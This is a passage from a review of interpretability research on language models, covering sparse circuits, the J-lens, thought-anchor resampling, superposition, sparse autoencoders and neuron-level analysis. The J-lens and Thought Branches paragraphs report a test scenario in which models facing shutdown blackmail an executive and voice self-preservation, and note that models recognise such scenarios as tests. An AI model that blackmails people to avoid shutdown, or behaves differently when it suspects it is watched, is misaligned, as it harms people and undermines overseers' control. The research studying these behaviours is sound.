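One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer activates two neurons. The first responds to either kind of mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 edges (individual weights).

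Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. An average is a poor way to count, which suggested to Gao and colleagues how to make the model fail. They put unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also made a nested list very long, which diluted the average, and the model closed it with one. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

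The small circuits could perform their tasks on their own, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance. Gao and colleagues also used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. However, they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. They could only partly interpret the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Some nodes with a clear meaning within a task also responded to other things outside it.

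Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. At a given total size, making a model sparser makes it more readable but worse at prediction. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best.

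They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to work in step, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

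### The J-lens and the J-space

A method from July 2026 gives up on tracing every connection and instead looks for concepts that a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

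where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the stream at a middle layer would change the stream after the last layer. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one context.

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own final matrix. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. The older logit lens applies the final matrix directly to activations from the middle layers. It works less well early in the network, where activations are not yet in the form the final matrix requires.

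When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

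They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken middle step with another of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model computes the middle step first. This is evidence against the concern that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8".

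The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by adding a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, yet it has a disproportionate influence on this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer 61% of the time, although it made up only 10–15% of the direction. Swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

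Many other computations bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the most severe version, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

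Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and that this is the part people can report and reason with. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who work on the theory, see several close similarities. Gurnee and colleagues also note differences, such as the lack of recurrent loops in a transformer, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

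The J-lens can reveal judgments that a model does not state but that matter for safety. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model remarked that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

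However, the lens gives an incomplete trace of a computation. It identifies concepts at successive layers but not the heads and neurons that produced them. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same word swap would work for 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language, and it worked in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

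### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

Removing the J-space hurt performance on math problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text stores intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold. Models trained to reason at length before answering constantly store results in text this way, which makes them harder to trace with any of the methods above.

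One obstacle is that attribution graphs and the J-lens depend on a chain of derivatives, which breaks at every new token. A model writes by drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities and using it as input for the next step. A slightly different activation usually leads to the same token and occasionally to a different one, so there is no gradual change to differentiate. Researchers can still take derivatives through a fixed text, but these leave out how a change would have altered the text itself. Experiments have a related problem, because deleting or rewriting a sentence may change everything the model writes afterward.

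Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by taking the sentence as their unit and rerunning the model many times. They studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on ten hard math problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens. For each sentence S, they let the model continue 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write something else in its place. They then calculated

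importance(S) = D(answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S is kept)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Only replacements with a clearly different meaning count.

The more obvious method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. By that measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most. With resampling, sentences that set a plan or reconsider an earlier step had the most influence. Bogdan and colleagues call these thought anchors. A calculation may be necessary for the answer but have little influence under resampling, because an earlier plan had already made the model nearly certain to do it.

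They also found "receiver" attention heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, again mostly those used for planning, checking or reconsidering. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating randomly chosen heads. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention method to a smaller version of the model and likewise found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones. But the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences under resampling, so attention is at best a rough guide to which sentences matter.

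After a sentence is resampled once, the model may still express the same idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measured importance using only the texts without the idea.

They applied this to the same blackmail scenario with four open reasoning models. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, even though they seem to explain the behavior. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 in this scenario and found words including "survival" and "preservation". The results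 don't conflict, because the models were different, but they show why finding a concept in a model doesn't establish that it drives the model's decision.

Macar and colleagues also found that the way researchers edit the text affects what they conclude. When they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns that were handwritten or taken from another text, the average effect on the final decision was close to zero. When they had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these insertions eliminated blackmail. A reasoning step can therefore look unimportant just because the model ignores or corrects an unnatural edit.

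Some influences are spread across many sentences of a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the solution and let the model finish. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Hinted solutions also used "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check.

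## Do networks store more concepts than they have neurons?

Small networks built to test this question store more concepts than they have neurons. Large language models probably do too, but nobody can count the concepts they use because nobody has a list of them.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. The activation for a given input is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use more than m directions by letting them overlap. Olah and colleagues already suspected this when they found neurons with several meanings. The overlap causes interference, because reading off one concept also picks up a little of any overlapping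 concept that is active at the same time.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied when this cost is worth paying in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n features, most of which are zero on any given occasion. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the network then tries to restore it:

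output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The single hidden number is then the first feature minus the second.

| Input | Hidden number | Before ReLU | Output |
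|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The network recovers either feature exactly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they cancel, and the output is the same as if neither were there. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both occur once in 10,000 inputs. A network that reserved its one dimension for the first feature would miss the second once in 100 inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the average squared errors, which are 2p² when the features share the dimension and p when only one feature uses it, where p is the probability that each feature is active. When p is 1%, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing gives the lower error as long as p is below one half.

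The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each of the two features, however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature the network has stored.

Three features fit into two dimensions similarly, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the directions stayed at right angles as long as the features were common. As the features became rarer, the models stored extra ones, first in opposite pairs like the one above, and eventually stored them all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) identifies a stage in between, where some features overlap while the model leaves others out.

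Superposition might help real networks a great deal, because most concepts are absent from most text. In one theoretical setting that Shi and colleagues review, the number of dimensions needed for a linear readout grows with roughly the square of the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. Some theorists also think superposition helps explain scaling laws.

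Neurons that respond to several features don't prove that a network uses superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and you rotate both feature directions together by 45 degrees, each neuron will respond to both features. But the directions will still be at right angles, so the features won't interfere.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found another cause of neurons with several meanings. Such neurons appeared even in networks trained with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition. For example, a network with a single on–off neuron might have to handle four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly but can only give the other three words equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.82. If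 the neuron is on in two situations, the network always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. In 2026 some researchers went further and argued that the field had misdiagnosed superposition altogether.

If the hypothesis is right, the weights are also hard to interpret, because overlapping directions produce nonzero weights between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole network rather than its behavior on one prompt. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights.

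### Undoing the sharing

Nobody can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one in general, but it becomes possible if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero. A sparse autoencoder relies on this. For an activation a, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

â = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each item i in the dictionary has one direction eᵢ for detecting it and another, dᵢ, for writing it back. The number fᵢ measures how active the item is, â is the attempted copy of a, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

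‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few dictionary items are active on each input, and λ sets the balance between the two. The objective doesn't measure meaning or what the network does with the activation afterwards. Researchers hope that the description with the lowest total penalty will use the network's own features, and they usually call the dictionary items "features" as well. Bricken and colleagues chose this method over stronger algorithms partly because the stronger ones might recover features that the network couldn't access.

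Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 items. One item responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the item is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the item's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responds to Arabic script this selectively, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Repeating the procedure on a second transformer, trained from a different random start, produced an item whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first. The researchers chose examples that were easy to check, but the Arabic item is still a strong example of an interpretable direction that a neuron-by-neuron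 search would miss.

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 items were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

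In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one dictionary item responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this item at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another item responds to errors in computer code but not to misspellings in ordinary English. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. These experiments show that at least some items affect the model in the way their labels suggest, but not that the dictionary is complete or that its items are the units the model uses.

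### Dictionaries of the wrong concepts

Larger dictionaries tend to split one item into several narrower ones. This may show the network in finer detail, but the training objective also rewards splitting when the data has no finer structure. In a test by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct dictionary had two items. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed items scored better on the objective than the best two-item dictionary. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found that a simple binary property of position in the sentences about Mary and John was spread over at least ten items with no obvious meaning of their own.

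A second problem is absorption, in which a specific dictionary item takes over cases that belong to a general one. Chanin and colleagues studied it in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One item was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own item. When they switched off the item for "short", the model's score for the correct first letter dropped sharply, but it didn't drop if they first removed the "begins with S" direction from that item. The item for "short" had therefore absorbed the first-letter information.

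The penalty on activity explains why this happens. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles. On the word "short", an accurate dictionary uses both items, each with activity 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An absorbing dictionary uses only the "short" item, which points along the sum of the two directions. The copy is equally good, but the penalty is √2 times λ, or about 1.4λ. Anyone using the "begins with S" item to find words beginning with S would then miss "short" without any warning. The two directions in this example don't overlap, so absorption is a fault of the method and isn't evidence against superposition.

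Changing the dictionary size doesn't solve both problems. Shi and colleagues report a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries in which larger ones copied the activations better but had more absorption. The one exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, a design in which increasingly large portions of the dictionary must each be able to copy the activation. Dictionaries that are too small instead merge features that often occur together.

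Training a dictionary twice on the same data can also produce different items. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the items and counted two as the same if their directions were close (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of the items matched, and for a dictionary of 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the items in each appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

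The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated how often each item reappeared. The average was about 75%, and most items reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the unstable items did little harm to the copy or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable items as stable ones. Many unstable items responded to word fragments or punctuation. Together, however, the unstable items covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the dictionaries seem to divide the same region in different ways.

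Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's dictionary contains the right items. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variance. In a second test, on real language models, they kept some of the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest. Shi and colleagues report that such dictionaries scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well descriptions predict an item's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions even from autoencoders trained on random networks.

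Finally, part of the activation stays out of reach however large the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, fitted the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

where D is the number of items. This gives about 31% for 16,000 items and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation, so a better method might get past it. But the error isn't just noise: its size is largely predictable from the activation, and large dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones. Some of what is missing may be information that is active on nearly every input, which a penalty on activity discourages the dictionary from representing. Large dictionaries also waste much of their capacity. About 65% of the items in the biggest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were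 never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Concepts that lie on curves

All these methods assume that a concept has one direction and varies only in strength. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clear exception in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a line ends, a model must track how many characters the line contains so far, though it receives only tokens.

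The model stores the character count along a curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985). When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The curve is a compromise between using 150 separate directions, which would waste space, and using a single direction, which would make neighboring counts too hard to tell apart.

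The model also computes with this curve. It represents the line's width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. Each head's match is then strongest when a particular number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. This resembles the rotations in the modular addition networks, but here researchers found the geometry in a commercial language model. To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for another count, which changed whether the model ended the line.

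A sparse autoencoder represents such a curve as separate features. Ten features covered the character count. One, for example, was active between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. Together they reproduced the curve quite well, but a researcher looking at any one of them would see a detector for a seemingly arbitrary range of character counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax".

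Days and months appear as circles in several models. Engels and colleagues found that patching only the plane containing the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. Prieto and colleagues showed that a similar circle can arise from compressing twelve ordinary features, one for each month, that tend to occur together, so a circle doesn't by itself show that the model treats the month as one curved quantity. Even the clearest curves lie within a few dimensions that researchers can find by linear methods. The strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, which gives each concept one direction, looks wrong for counts, but a looser form that allows each concept a small subspace fits the evidence so far.

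### Are the dictionaries useful anyway?

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best available tool. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. They trained detectors on some kinds of prompts and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), then tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few dictionary items to generalize better, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

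Instead, a plain linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single dictionary item could fit even the training examples. About 20 items together could, but they did worse than the plain probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse when they used the dictionary's copy of the activations, so the copy had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues couldn't say how much of the failure came from the dictionary, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They moved most of their effort to other research, though they kept the autoencoder as one tool among several.

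Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested detectors under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabeled data. The autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers, reports that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. Wu and colleagues compared ways to steer a model toward a given concept, and simple prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 while dictionary items scored 0.165. Shi and colleagues report that choosing the items more carefully later brought them close to a fine-tuned model, though still below prompting.

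Defenders of the method reply that these tests all begin with a concept that someone has already named. A probe needs labeled examples of what it should detect, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best dictionary items for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the plain probes too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods can also expose such flaws, so the dictionary may just be more convenient.

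The counting study is better evidence for the reply. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain the line breaks with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned from the dictionary items which quantities to look for, then replaced the items with the simpler description in terms of curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* repeated part of the study in open models and again found items that track position in the line. The labels other language models wrote for these items often missed their role in counting, so a researcher searching the dictionary by label could have overlooked them.

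## Are neurons or weights better units than learned features?

Neurons in recent language models are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023. It is less clear whether they can replace learned features, because a large model uses very many neurons for every token it predicts. Some researchers instead split the weights into simple parts. This method also accounts for attention, but it has so far worked only on small networks.

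Both approaches respond to problems with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries come from a second network and can differ between training runs. Neurons are already parts of the network being studied, and a decomposition of that network's weights must add up to its actual weights.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, one of the researchers who helped introduce superposition, now thinks they misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he re-examines the image network in which he and Olah had found neurons with several unrelated meanings. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

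If a network puts unrelated concepts into one neuron merely because they rarely interfere, a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron, and must separate them before doing any other work. "Zoom In" supported this view with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car concept there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

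Hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense, which was another reason to give up on neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and the weak tools of the time. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

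He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Africa (2026), summarizing the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, also reports that layers cut down to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

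Cammarata changed the suspected cause and the mess went away, which is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about superposition in general. Small artificial networks overlap their features when the features are rare enough, and a language model has to handle far more rare concepts than an image classifier.

### One main job per pole

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one kind of input comes to detect related inputs, and then inputs related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had two unrelated triggers. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they were also extending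 to related inputs.

A neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" sends later layers the same kind of signal for each, so those layers need input from other neurons to distinguish them. The shared history of the two inputs explains why one neuron responds to both, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity.

His figures for language models count "poles" rather than neurons. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

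activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input, g and u are lists of the neuron's weights, and the function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3, the gate is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If g · x is −3, the gate is close to zero, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for the same values of u · x. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. A strong negative activation adds a multiple of −w, which can mean something different from w, so researchers treat positive and negative activations as separate poles of the neuron.

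In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to any one of them.

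The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. Including weak activations mostly adds related topics. Some jobs that seemed unrelated were mistakes by the tool, which judged context only from the preceding text. The Titanic neuron, for example, was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He didn't think a single score mattered much but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

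### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which Cammarata coauthored, tests the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

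They first tested whether the weak activations matter. At every layer, the experts that process a token have 4,096 neurons between them, and the researchers set all but the 320 with the strongest activations to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The weak activations, where a neuron's topic is most blurred, therefore matter fairly little to the model's predictions.

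Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different roles a neuron plays. Texts that look unrelated can require the same computation, so they traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

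Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, had to predict the neuron's behavior:

- It judged whether the neuron would activate in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. These estimates repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
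- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because random text is rarely about Colorado and even a vague description would pass. The repair test is much harder to pass, because the description must give the strength of the activation at particular words, and the model's predictions show whether the description was right.

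### What a neuron writes

Researchers had already been describing neurons automatically for years by 2024, when the research group Transluce released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same size to write the descriptions cheaply, and these scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

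Such descriptions concern what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers should also look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One late neuron in the same Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the same thing, which promotes the word "John". The automated description of this neuron doesn't mention John, so a reader who relied on it would miss this effect.

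Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in Anthropic's fellowship program, used the J-lens to see which words the neurons' output vectors promote. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This measure differs from Cammarata's in that it counts only concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron that promoted words about ships in one text and words about tax in another would not be counted.

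They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers an older worry that each layer might encode information in its own way. Shone and Dunlap agree that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This addresses another worry, that facts are spread over too many neurons to interpret.

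*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical safety tasks. It selected neurons by what activates them and what they write to the residual stream, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, so it needed no labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labeled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

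Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately hidden in a model through further training. They helped show that most tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Overall, as with sparse autoencoders, a plain trained classifier is still hard to beat when labeled data is available, but using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary first.

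### Hundreds of thousands of neurons per token

The sparsity result came from one model, and results differ in other models. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The tests allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The other families that don't use experts followed the same pattern less steeply:

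| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction, the number of units used matters more than the share. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which imitated the MLP layers imperfectly, used only about 235 units at a typical token, while the largest Gemma 3 model used about 286,000 neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for one token without some way to group them.

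Controlling a particular behavior takes far fewer neurons than keeping the model's overall loss low. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also traced a circuit that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, like the one Lindsey and colleagues found with a transcoder. They concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder. The two counts are compatible because choosing between "is" and "are" depends on a small difference within a prediction, while keeping the overall loss low requires preserving everything else the model has learned about the next token.

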